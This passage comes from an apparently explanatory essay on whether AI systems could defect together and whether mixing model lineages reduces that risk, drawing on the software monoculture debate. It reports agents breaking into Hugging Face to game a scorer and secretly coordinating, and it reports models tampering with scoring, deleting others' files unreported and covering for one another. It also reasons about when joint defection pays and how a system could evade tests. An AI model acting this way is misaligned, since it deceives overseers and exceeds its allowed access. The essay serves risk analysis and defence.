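Several of these tendencies seem to have worked together in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 active during the attack, more than 90% joined quickly.

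OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful to many of them and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, although cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

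The agents did act together, on a large scale and against rules they understood, but this does not show that they shared a long-term aim. They were trying to pass a test, and where Wijk and colleagues found them planning to falsify records, they meant to fool the scorer, not people. They attacked as soon as they found a way in, rather than waiting for a better time, and activity fell when many of their runs ended.

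The agents were persistent. OpenAI says a message board first appeared during training in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the company shut down the agents' messaging in early July and that they soon set up a replacement. This does not show that they were patient enough to pass up chances to misbehave, perhaps for years, until success was likely. The laboratory experiments could not have revealed such patience either, because they lasted for a single task or a few rounds.

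Waiting to defect together becomes harder as the number of instances grows. Suppose 1,000 instances are waiting, and each has one chance in 100,000 per day of acting too soon. Together they have about a 1% chance per day of giving the plan away, so the first slip comes after 100 days on average. For an even chance of reaching ten years without a slip, each instance's daily chance of acting too soon would have to be about one in five million. Operators should therefore investigate small, strange failures carefully, since an instance that acted too soon might just look broken.

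### Coups, warlords and the reasons to join in

Even if AI systems wanted more influence than people would give them, they might not defect together. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argued about this in the comments under Christiano's 2019 essay.

Ngo pointed out that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. As an analogy, Ngo imagined every world leader staging a coup at the same time. Society might already be unable to recover from that, but such coups remain unlikely because the leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to bind themselves to an agreement that would hold even after the coups.

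Dai replied that some systems might gain more influence from a catastrophe than from continuing to follow the rules. They might expect people to take back control later, or see a chance to seize resources in the confusion. Dai also doubted that mass defection needs strong coordination, noting that many Chinese military commanders became warlords without it in the early twentieth century. Dai thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because most of them, especially in rich democracies, could not advance their values that way.

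A simple calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose a system gains G if a joint defection succeeds and loses L if it fails, compared with continuing to obey. If q is the probability that enough others join for it to succeed, defecting pays when qG > (1 − q)L, or

q > L / (G + L).

A system that would lose nine times as much from a failed defection as it would gain from a successful one needs to be more than 90% sure that the others will defect too. If the potential loss and gain are equal, it needs to be more than 50% sure. Ngo argues that influential systems have a lot to lose from failure. Dai argues that a system that expects to lose its influence anyway could have little to lose and a lot to gain.

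Central authority in China fell apart after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, so the warlords had less punishment to fear. Christiano expected a failure to begin in a similar period of heightened vulnerability. Many of the warlords then fought one another, so AI systems that defect may also have no common aim. Rival defectors could still leave a city without electricity. However, the warlords broke away over years, which gives no reason to expect AI systems to act within the same hour.

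Ngo's analogy to world leaders is also weaker for copies of one model, because the copies might all want the same outcome. Leaders need a binding agreement because each has separate interests and could betray the others afterwards. The copies' success in the matching games suggests that they could predict one another more easily, which would raise q. But copies with identical weights could still have different interests, because each might care most about its own task, just as identical twins can compete for the same job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes made sacrifices for the group and sometimes came into conflict with one another.

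The evidence on policing is mixed too. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept most of the cheating from spreading. But models in the shutdown experiments covered for one another, and nearly all the agents active during the Hugging Face attack joined it. Eric Drexler, who has long studied advanced AI, has argued that differences between AI systems can make collusion hard.

By the end of the exchange, Ngo thought the main question was whether a group of systems strong enough to cause a catastrophe and benefit from it could coordinate despite opposition from other systems. This seemed difficult to Ngo if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Ngo was very unsure, but thought AI systems would probably reach that point if nobody learned to give them the right aims. Operators have some influence over this because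 they decide how much each model controls. If instances of one model control most of a country's power stations and would act alike, their combined power is closer to a country's than a company's, even if each instance controls only one station.

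## How independent models from different developers are

An operator can limit the power of any one model by buying from several developers. This helps against coordinated defection only if the models would not all defect on the same occasion. Whether they would is hard to test, so most researchers have instead studied how often models make the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and two models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they agree only a third of the time, though unrelated models would probably agree somewhat more often because some wrong options are more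 tempting than others. Models with the same provider or the same architecture (the basic design of the network) had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when provider and architecture both differed.

Operators would choose the strongest models for critical work, and those are the models whose errors are most alike. Strong models can still fail together less often than weaker ones. Two strong models that are wrong on the same 2% of questions fail together on 2%, while two weaker models that are each wrong on 20%, independently of each other, fail together on 4%.

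In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how a change of developer affects the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. In a pool of 15 models, the average correlation was 0.53 for two models of the same family and 0.46 for two of different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a separate comparison, errors in repeated answers from one model were correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar quality. Most of the gain in independence therefore seems to come from using a different model, and little of it from using a different developer's model.

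Chen also measured the co-failure rate, which is how often every model in a group is wrong on the same item. Out of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of AI models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also have faulty answer keys, so that a correct answer would be marked wrong.

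Chen's explanation is a common cause. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model is wrong independently with probability a. The co-failure rate of m models is then

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

If π is 5% and a is 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions, and ten models fail together on almost exactly 5%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below π, just as adding channels to a voting system cannot remove common-cause failures.

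Pairwise correlations, however accurate, are not enough to determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose a grid company tests two trios of models on the same four questions, one trio for its northern control room and one for its southern.

| Question | Wrong in the northern trio | Wrong in the southern trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | D, E and F |
| 2 | A and C | D |
| 3 | B and C | E |
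| 4 | None | F |

In both trios, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. Each pair looks independent, because two independent models that are each wrong half the time would be wrong together a quarter of the time. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that all three models get wrong, is 25% for the southern trio and zero for the northern trio.

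The northern trio is nevertheless worse at majority voting. Two of its three models are wrong on three of the four questions, while the southern trio's majority is wrong on only one. Operators therefore need to measure the failure that their own arrangement cannot survive. That is all three models failing together if one loyal model is enough to raise the alarm, or any two failing together if two must outvote the third.

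Multiple-choice exams also make joint failures harder to see, because at least one model usually guesses right. If 50 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all are wrong is less than one in a million. Chen found no question that all 52 models missed among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Chen then removed the options from 79 such questions and had models write their own answers. On ten of the 79 (12.7%), every model was wrong. Five AI models graded these answers, which adds some uncertainty, but the change is large. Planning a repair or rerouting power has no list of options either, so the written version is probably the better guide to joint failures in infrastructure.

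### Choosing models that differ

If some pairs of models fail more independently than others, an operator would like to know which before relying on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find out using file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models write in similar ways, their texts joined together compress better than the two apart. The distance between texts x and y is

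(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined. If each text compresses to 100 kilobytes and the joined text to 200, they have no patterns in common and the distance is 1. If the joined text takes up only 120 kilobytes, the distance is 0.2.

Tieman and Markou measured how much 38 models differed in about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts, after removing differences due only to how often each character appeared. They then measured how often the same models chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of exam questions, correcting for chance. The score for shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, which is 48% less. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared errors, as the score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for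 those furthest apart.

This is a promising way to compare models whose makers reveal little about them, but it has limits. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. Before the correction for character frequencies, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more failures, so the result depends on that correction. Tieman and Markou studied existing pairs and did not test whether a group of models chosen for their differences is more reliable. They argue that diversity has to be defined by the failure it is meant to prevent. By that standard, their measure applies to wrong answers and has not yet been shown to apply to disobedience.

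### Different tendencies to cheat

Tests of cheating bear more directly on defection, because an agent that cheats could often do the task honestly or report that it can't. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and filed no report.

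Among 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also varied widely among Google's own models: Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. An operator who knew only that a model came from Google would therefore know very little about how often it cheats. The vendor's name is of some use, since the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a poor substitute for testing the particular model.

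These rates also don't show whether models cheat in the same scenarios. Suppose two models each cheat in five scenarios out of 100. Their published averages would be the same whether or not those scenarios overlap, but the overlap matters if an operator has each model check the other's work. The check may fail in all five scenarios if both models cheat in the same ones, whereas with no overlap, an honest model would check every case of cheating.

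Models from different developers can share a tendency to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took forbidden shortcuts in tests of hacking skill. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, regards its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. The same two developers' models did best in Gray Swan's tests, so good conduct on one kind of task does not guarantee it on another.

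Models that share a tendency may still respond differently to the same circumstances. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, all but one cheated. The strictest set, which listed what was forbidden and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to. These differences make it less likely that a single event would trigger every lineage at once, at least for this kind of misconduct.

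### What ties lineages together

Models from rival companies resemble one another partly because they learn from much of the same public text, which includes facts, errors, and fiction about machines that turn on people.

Models from different developers also learn from one another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens. A developer may generate training text with an existing model, or train one model on the answers of another. It may also collect web pages that a model wrote, perhaps without knowing it. If any amount of such text made two models related, nearly all recent models would belong to one lineage, so lineage diversity is a matter of degree.

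Training on another model's outputs can pass on traits that nobody could spot in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues first showed this by giving a model a fondness for a certain animal and having it write lists of numbers. After they filtered out everything but the numbers, a second model trained on the lists came to favour the same animal. In these number-list experiments, the effect mostly failed to appear when the two models had started from different random weights, which suggested that hidden traits could spread within a lineage but not between lineages.

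In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) found that preferences passed between small research models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but the effect was much weaker across model families. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and another family, OLMo, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

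*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) had dismissed the whole effect as a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on instead. The transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the instructions used in its training, and in 13% when those instructions were absent. The original model named wolves 9% of the time.

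Tang and colleagues did get transfer while retraining all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. But the models in the June experiments were more than 20 times larger than theirs and had already learned to hold conversations, so they are more like commercial models. Hidden transfer between rival lineages therefore looks possible but probably weak, and easy to disrupt. The traits were also harmless, mostly preferences for certain animals, and a readiness to attack one's operator might be easier or harder to transfer.

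A trait that does pass from one model to another can persist through later models. Vo and colleagues built chains of ten models, training each one on number lists from the one before. The model at the head of the chain mentioned owls in every answer about animals. On average, its first successor did so in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the untreated model never did. When the researchers removed the usual opening instructions, the tenth models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait on every test prompt. A model can therefore pass a test of its behaviour and still carry an inherited trait that other instructions would bring out. All the models in a chain started from the same base model and used LoRA, so this is evidence about persistence within a lineage.

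Developers may share weaknesses in their safety training as well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods of making models safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the usual way of building models. They reward a model according to human ratings, reward it according to another AI's ratings, or train it under a weaker AI's supervision. All three can fail under the same five conditions:

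- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Later training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model applies what it learned in a dangerous way in new situations.

The methods that use AI supervisors can also fail if the AI systems collude. Dung and Mai found more variety among the less common methods. Two of these, having models debate before a human judge and adjusting a model's internal representations, largely work where the other fails. A proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals avoids most of the failure conditions, but it would probably be less capable than its rivals, so companies have little reason to build it.

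Dung and Mai asked whether one developer gains much by combining methods. Their reasoning extends to several developers, because if all of them rely mainly on the cheap methods, whatever makes one company's training fail could make the others' fail too. This judgement is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They compare whether each method could fail under each condition, but don't estimate how likely failure is. Two companies could use the same fallible method and have it fail at only one of them.

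### From shared mistakes to shared motives

Correlated mistakes on exams are weak evidence of correlated motives. A wrong answer usually comes from a hard question or a gap in knowledge, as when Knight and Leveson's students got the same geometry wrong, whereas defection is a choice by a capable system. Two doctors from the same medical school may overlook the same rare disease without either wishing patients harm, and people who would make quite different mistakes on an exam may still join the same strike.

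How far the evidence should move anyone depends on how often models would make similar mistakes anyway. Suppose that someone puts the chance that two lineages share a hostile disposition at 10%. Suppose also that 90% of pairs with such a disposition have highly correlated errors, but so do 75% of pairs without one. Finding highly correlated errors then raises the 10% only to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

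These numbers are invented, but the real value of the second is probably high, since Kim and colleagues found correlated errors among strong models in general.

The cheating rates are another reason for caution. They differ nearly 80-fold between models, although models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. This suggests, but only weakly, that models can make similar mistakes and still differ in how often they cheat, because researchers measured mistakes and cheating on different sets of models. If so, the reverse is also possible, and two models that answer exam questions differently could both have learned, from similar rewards, to pass a test by any means available.

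Exam results still have some bearing on motives, because they show that common data and methods can affect models from different companies in the same way, and the same influences could plausibly produce common inclinations. One such inclination appeared in the shutdown experiments, where models from both American and Chinese developers sometimes protected other models. But even a perfect measure of motives would not show whether models would defect together, since two systems with unrelated aims could still defect on the same day if both saw the same opportunity and each expected the other to take it.

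### A more direct measurement

A better test would put models from different lineages into the same realistic situations, give each a chance to gain something by acting against its operator, and record which ones take it. For models A and B, testers could then calculate

P(both misbehave) / [P(A misbehaves) × P(B misbehaves)].

A ratio of 1 means that one model's misconduct makes the other's no more likely. If two independent models each misbehave in 50 of 1,000 situations, both should misbehave in about 2.5 of them. If testers find 40 such situations, the ratio is 40 divided by 2.5, or 16. For groups of three or more, testers would have to count joint misconduct directly because, as with the two control rooms, pairwise figures don't show how often the whole group misbehaves together.

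Some of the situations should include a public cue, such as news of a war, that could trigger a joint defection without the models exchanging messages. The instructions should also vary, since the same words can restrain one model and provoke another. Testers would also need to give the models the memory and tools they have in deployment, which Tieman and Markou expect could widen or narrow the differences between models.

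Showing that joint misconduct is rare takes many trials. If testers see none in n independent situations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 25 situations that limit is 12%, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 situations. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those tested.

A system waiting to defect might also recognise a test and behave well. Measuring internal activity could help, as it did with the hidden preference for owls. But Vo and colleagues knew which trait they were looking for and built their measure from models they had trained to have it. Testers have no confirmed example of a model planning a coordinated defection, and a measure built from a model trained to imitate such planning might miss a real plan.

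## The software monoculture debate

Running several models from different lineages would cost more than running one, so even if tests showed that such models seldom misbehave together, operators would have to judge whether the extra safety was worth the money. Computer security experts debated a similar choice in the 2000s, when nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows. They called this reliance on one system a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop over a wide area.

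### The case against one dominant system

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that a single flaw can bring down most computers if nearly all of them use the same operating system, the basic software that runs a computer and its other programs.

Geer and his co-authors argued that only two kinds of computer attack could endanger a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls. Governments can protect these few targets by concentrating money and people on them. The other kind spreads from machine to machine. A worm, which is a program that copies itself across a network, spreads fastest when every computer it reaches has the flaw it exploits. By one estimate, Windows had more than 97% of the market, so the writer of a worm could assume that almost any computer it reached ran Windows. Redundancy gives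 no protection against such a worm, because it infects the spare computers too. Geer and his co-authors therefore wanted a mixture of systems, much as farmers plant several crops so that one blight cannot destroy them all.

Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), later put numbers on the danger. Suppose a company has y computers, each with a probability x of catching an infection from outside, and any infection spreads to all the others. The chance that the company loses everything is

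1 − (1 − x)ʸ.

Suppose 5,000 computers run the same system, and an infection in one spreads to all the others. If each computer has an independent one in 7,200 chance of being infected from outside, the chance of losing all 5,000 is about 50%. If half of them ran a second system, and infections could not cross between the two, that chance would fall to about 9%.

Part of the 2003 argument was about Microsoft rather than monoculture. Geer and colleagues thought that Microsoft tied its programs together so tightly that customers could not leave, and that the resulting complexity caused flaws. They used a rule of thumb based on code size, not a count of flaws, to estimate that Windows had 15–35 times as many flaws as rival systems.

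"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) proposes that Microsoft publish the specifications others need to write compatible software, and offer programs such as Office on rival systems. It opposes a government breakup of Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since that would only create two monopolies. It also proposes that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. Even that limit may have been too high, since a 2005 article by Dan Geer cites work by Sean Gorman in which the risk rose sharply once one system reached 43% of the connected computers.

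Geer lost his job just after the report was published, and possibly because of it. He was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had Microsoft as a customer. The report came out on a Wednesday, and Geer told reporters that day that the opinions were his own. On Thursday @stake announced his departure and said his last day had been Tuesday. *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (HeraldNet, 2003) reports that @stake would not say whether he had resigned or been fired, and that both companies denied Microsoft was involved. *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003) reports that nine academics had already declined to sign the report. Geer said they found it "too hot for their position", although one of them, Avi Rubin, gave other reasons. Whether or not Microsoft played a part in Geer's departure, a dominant supplier is often a customer or funder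 of the experts best placed to warn about it.

### The objections

*Monoculture*, a pair of short articles by Geer and Aucsmith (2003), presents both sides. Dave Aucsmith, of Microsoft, replied that companies standardise because one kind of computer is cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Many also write their own programs, and would have to rewrite them for each additional system. He pointed out that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to keep one design defect from grounding its fleet.

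After the Slammer worm disrupted Continental Airlines in 2003, its security director, Andre Gold, considered diversifying the airline's software. He told eWeek (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that the decision came down to economics, because each system would need its own specialists. Government was no more eager to diversify. Geer noted in 2005 that the US Department of Homeland Security had more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software.

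Marcus Ranum, another security expert, thought the whole comparison with crops was wrong. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, came to agree with part of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, part of a 2010 exchange with Ranum, he still considered monocultures dangerous but thought the report had made the remedy look too simple. Computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, antivirus software, updates and settings. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion it could have reached. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had made a similar point about the Blaster worm, which did relatively little harm to organisations with extra firewalls or up-to-date software.

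Schneier also thought that one system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by people who know each one less well. Two systems also provide very little diversity. Ireland's potatoes all caught the same rot in the 1840s because farmers had planted one variety, whereas South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds.

*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports a debate that year between Geer and Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. Charney pointed out that the Slammer worm infected far fewer than 1% of the machines on the Internet but still slowed the whole network, and he concluded that the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. The example is weaker support for that conclusion than Charney suggested, because the attacker did not control the uninfected machines. They were slowed by congestion on a shared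 network, which no choice of operating system could prevent.

The 2003 report itself contains a better reason to doubt that small amounts of diversity would help. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five flaws, and a worm could just as well exploit one flaw in each of three operating systems.

The most damaging objection to Geer's side was that a mixed network can be less secure than a uniform one. Attackers can choose its weakest part, and a company with two systems has two sets of flaws to watch. Securosis, a security research firm that largely sided with Ranum, added that small suppliers make the same types of mistake as large ones. It also thought that companies had become good at recovering by restoring data from backups and fixing the flaw. That is a fair description of ordinary break-ins, where the attacker usually wants to steal something, but it is less reassuring about attackers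 who set out to destroy the means of recovery, as those in Ukraine and Poland did.

### Making every copy different

Software diversity spread within operating systems rather than between them. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that the next version of Windows, Vista, would use address space layout randomisation. Geer told eWeek that this was "total vindication".

Many attacks make a program jump to a particular memory address, where the attacker expects to find useful code. Randomisation moves the main blocks of memory to unpredictable positions, so an address that works on one computer is probably wrong on the next, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Users notice nothing, and companies do not have to retrain staff or rewrite their software, so this kind of diversity avoids most of the costs Aucsmith listed.

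Address space layout randomization protects a large population better than it protects any one machine. If there are 65,536 possible layouts and a worm makes one guess on each of a million computers, it takes over about 15 of them. But a patient attacker targeting one computer may be able to keep guessing, or to make it leak an address. Because each block of memory moves as a unit, one leaked address can reveal where the rest of the block is.

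*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defense that needs no secret. It runs two variants of a program side by side and gives both the same input. One variant uses only memory addresses that begin with the binary digit 0, and the other uses only addresses that begin with 1. No full address is valid in both, so an attack that relies on one crashes at least one variant. A monitor detects the difference and stops both variants before any output leaves the machine. The attack fails even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

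John Knight, of the Knight–Leveson experiment, co-wrote the paper. Designers of N-variant systems choose a type of attack and build the variants so that it cannot succeed on both, rather than relying on people happening to make different mistakes.

The guarantee covers only that type of attack. An attack that uses relative positions ("40 places further on") can work on both variants described above. The monitor and the part that copies the inputs must also be trustworthy. Cox and colleagues count a shutdown as a success, which suits a web server better than a power station. Running everything twice also reduces performance. The two variants lengthened the response time by 17.6% on a lightly loaded web server and cut the amount of data served by 48% on a fully loaded one.

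### Flaws that operating systems share

When the seven experts wrote in 2003, they had little evidence on how many flaws different systems have in common. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) provided some, using data from the US National Vulnerability Database. It found 2,270 separate flaws in 11 operating systems for 1994 to 2011 and counted how many affected both systems in each pair.

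| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2000 | 153 | 495 | 3 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

Shared ancestry explains most of the overlap in flaws between operating systems. Debian and Red Hat come from different organisations, but both are versions of Linux and share much of their code, so nearly a third of Debian's flaws were also in Red Hat. Buying from both suppliers would have given less protection than a buyer might expect. Unrelated systems shared very few flaws, and nine of the 55 pairs shared none.

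Garcia and colleagues also considered a server that ran no unnecessary applications and that attackers could reach only over a network. For such a server, 18 pairs of systems shared no flaws. Only seven flaws affected four or more systems, and one affected six. Three of the seven, including the most widespread, were in the code for TCP, a protocol that computers use to exchange data. Schneier had warned that diversity is limited in this way because computers that communicate must follow common standards. The TCP flaws let attackers disrupt a system but did not expose or alter its data.

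These numbers matter for a group of four replicas, which can tolerate one compromised replica. If all four run the same operating system, an attacker can use one unknown flaw to take over all of them, but if they run four unrelated systems, the attacker will usually need two flaws to defeat the group.

The counts are probably somewhat low, because Garcia and colleagues found signs that some flaws affected more systems than the database listed. A count of known flaws also does not measure how much work it takes to find a new one in each system. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) do not consider software diversity a panacea, because its effectiveness is hard to measure reliably.

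### Breaking all or breaking any

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the attacker has to break every system or only one. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of n operating systems, independently of the others, the chance of breaking them all is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Different systems in use | Chance of breaking all | Chance of breaking at least one |
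|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Software diversity helps when an attacker must break every variant and hurts when breaking any one is enough. A hospital that keeps copies of its patient records on three different systems will almost certainly be able to read them on at least one, but a thief also has three systems to try. Geer was mainly worried about losing everything at once. Schneier's point about the weakest part applies to theft, because the thief only needs to break into the least secure system.

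Designers can sometimes change which case they are in. Littlewood and Strigini mention secret sharing, which splits data among several servers so that it can stay secret and recoverable even if a few servers are robbed or lost.

The proposed 50% limit falls between the two cases. If two systems each run half of a country's computers, the chance of losing all of them drops from 10% to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 10% to 19%. The average loss stays the same. The split helps if the country can manage for a while with half of its computers, but it hurts if losing half would already be a catastrophe. The same question arises in a formal model of AI lineages.

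### When AI searches for the flaws

In 2003, skilled people had to study each operating system to find its flaws, so a second system meant much more work for an attacker. By 2026, AI models can find flaws in many different products, and an attacker can search them all at once by running more copies. If this raises the chance of breaking each system from 10% to 50%, the chance of breaking both systems rises from 1% to 25%. Adding a second system then halves the chance of total failure, instead of cutting it by 90%.

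Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but a patch works only once operators install it. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Geer and colleagues observed that operators of critical infrastructure are especially slow to update, because they can't risk an update that causes a breakdown. These operators may therefore benefit least from faster discovery.

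AI also makes software diversity cheaper. If programming agents can write and maintain a second version of a company's software cheaply, Aucsmith's objection is much weaker. The two versions may still contain the same mistakes, as happened when coding agents repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment.

### Why AI models are a different case

A flaw in an operating system does nothing until somebody exploits it, but a defecting AI model is itself the attacker. This difference weakens Geer's critics' strongest argument. Firewalls, antivirus software and careful settings protected most computers from Storm and Blaster by keeping the worms out or stopping them from running. These defenses would do much less against a model that already works inside the network with its own login.

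The difference also undermines the N-variant design. Its monitor detects an attack only if it succeeds on one variant and visibly fails on the other. Two copies of a hostile model could receive the same input and issue the same harmful order, and the monitor would detect no mismatch.

Variation that is easy to add fails for a related reason. Randomising a program's memory layout is easy because it leaves the program's normal behaviour unchanged. An engineer could do something similar to an AI model by reordering the units in its neural network along with their connections. This would move the weights to different places in memory, but the model would give the same answers and keep whatever aims it had. Different instructions, or more randomness in choosing words, would change a copy's behaviour more, but not necessarily its aims. Giving models different aims probably requires different training,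 which is more like building a second operating system than rearranging the first one's memory.

Monoculture has one advantage that carries over to AI. Geer acknowledged in 2005 that an organisation whose computers are all alike can manage its risks consistently. If investigators found a hostile disposition in one instance, an operator that used a single model would know to suspect every other instance, while an operator that used five model lineages would have to examine each lineage. But the operator with a single model would have no other model to switch to.

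## When a mix of model lineages lowers the risk and when it raises it

Adding a model lineage can make a country's infrastructure safer or less safe, depending on how many systems an attack needs. Suppose AI systems fill five roles: dispatching electricity, routing freight, settling payments, running the telephone network and maintaining the software for the other four. Each lineage has a 5% chance of defecting in a given year. If one lineage fills all five roles, it defects in all of them or in none, so an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding however many roles it needs. If five lineages fill one role each and defect independently, the chance is about 23% for an attack that needs any one role and about 1 in 3 million for an attack that needs all five.

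| Roles the attack needs | One lineage in all roles | Five independent lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5% | 23% |
| Any two | 5% | 2.3% |
| Any three | 5% | 0.12% |
| Any four | 5% | 0.003% |
| All five | 5% | 0.00003% |

With five lineages, an attack that needs every role succeeds about three times in 10 million (0.05⁵). An attack that needs only one role fails only if all five lineages stay loyal, which has a 77% chance (0.95⁵). The average loss is a quarter of a role per year either way, just as the average loss is the same with the islands of a grid.

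Five lineages are safer than one only if each lineage's chance of defecting is low enough. That chance must be below about 13% when an attack needs two roles, and below 50% when it needs three.

Real lineages would not be fully independent. If a tenth of each lineage's 5% risk came from a cause that would make all five defect at once, the chance of losing every role would be about 0.5%, still a tenth of the risk with a single lineage.

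### The danger function

Few catastrophes would need an exact number of roles, so a more flexible approach uses a danger function, which describes how the probability of catastrophe grows with the share of deployed AI systems that have defected. Cleo Nardo used it in *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an online essay about a developer that has many models and cannot be sure that any of them is loyal. The developer has the best chance of avoiding any defection if it deploys only copies of its most trusted model, while a mixture gives the best chance that some systems stay loyal.

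Whether a mix of model lineages lowers or raises the risk depends on the shape of the danger function. If it is convex, each further defection adds more danger than the one before, and most of the danger comes from nearly everything defecting. If it is concave, each further defection adds less, and the first few add most of the danger.

In a follow-up in February 2026, Nardo gave the danger function a formula,

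d(x) = c·x^η,

where x is the share of systems that have defected and c is the probability of catastrophe if all of them do. The exponent η (eta) sets the shape. The function is convex if η is above 1, a straight line if η is 1, and concave if η is below 1. With c at 50%, the defection of half the systems has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe if η is 3, a 25% chance if η is 1, and a 35% chance if η is 0.5.

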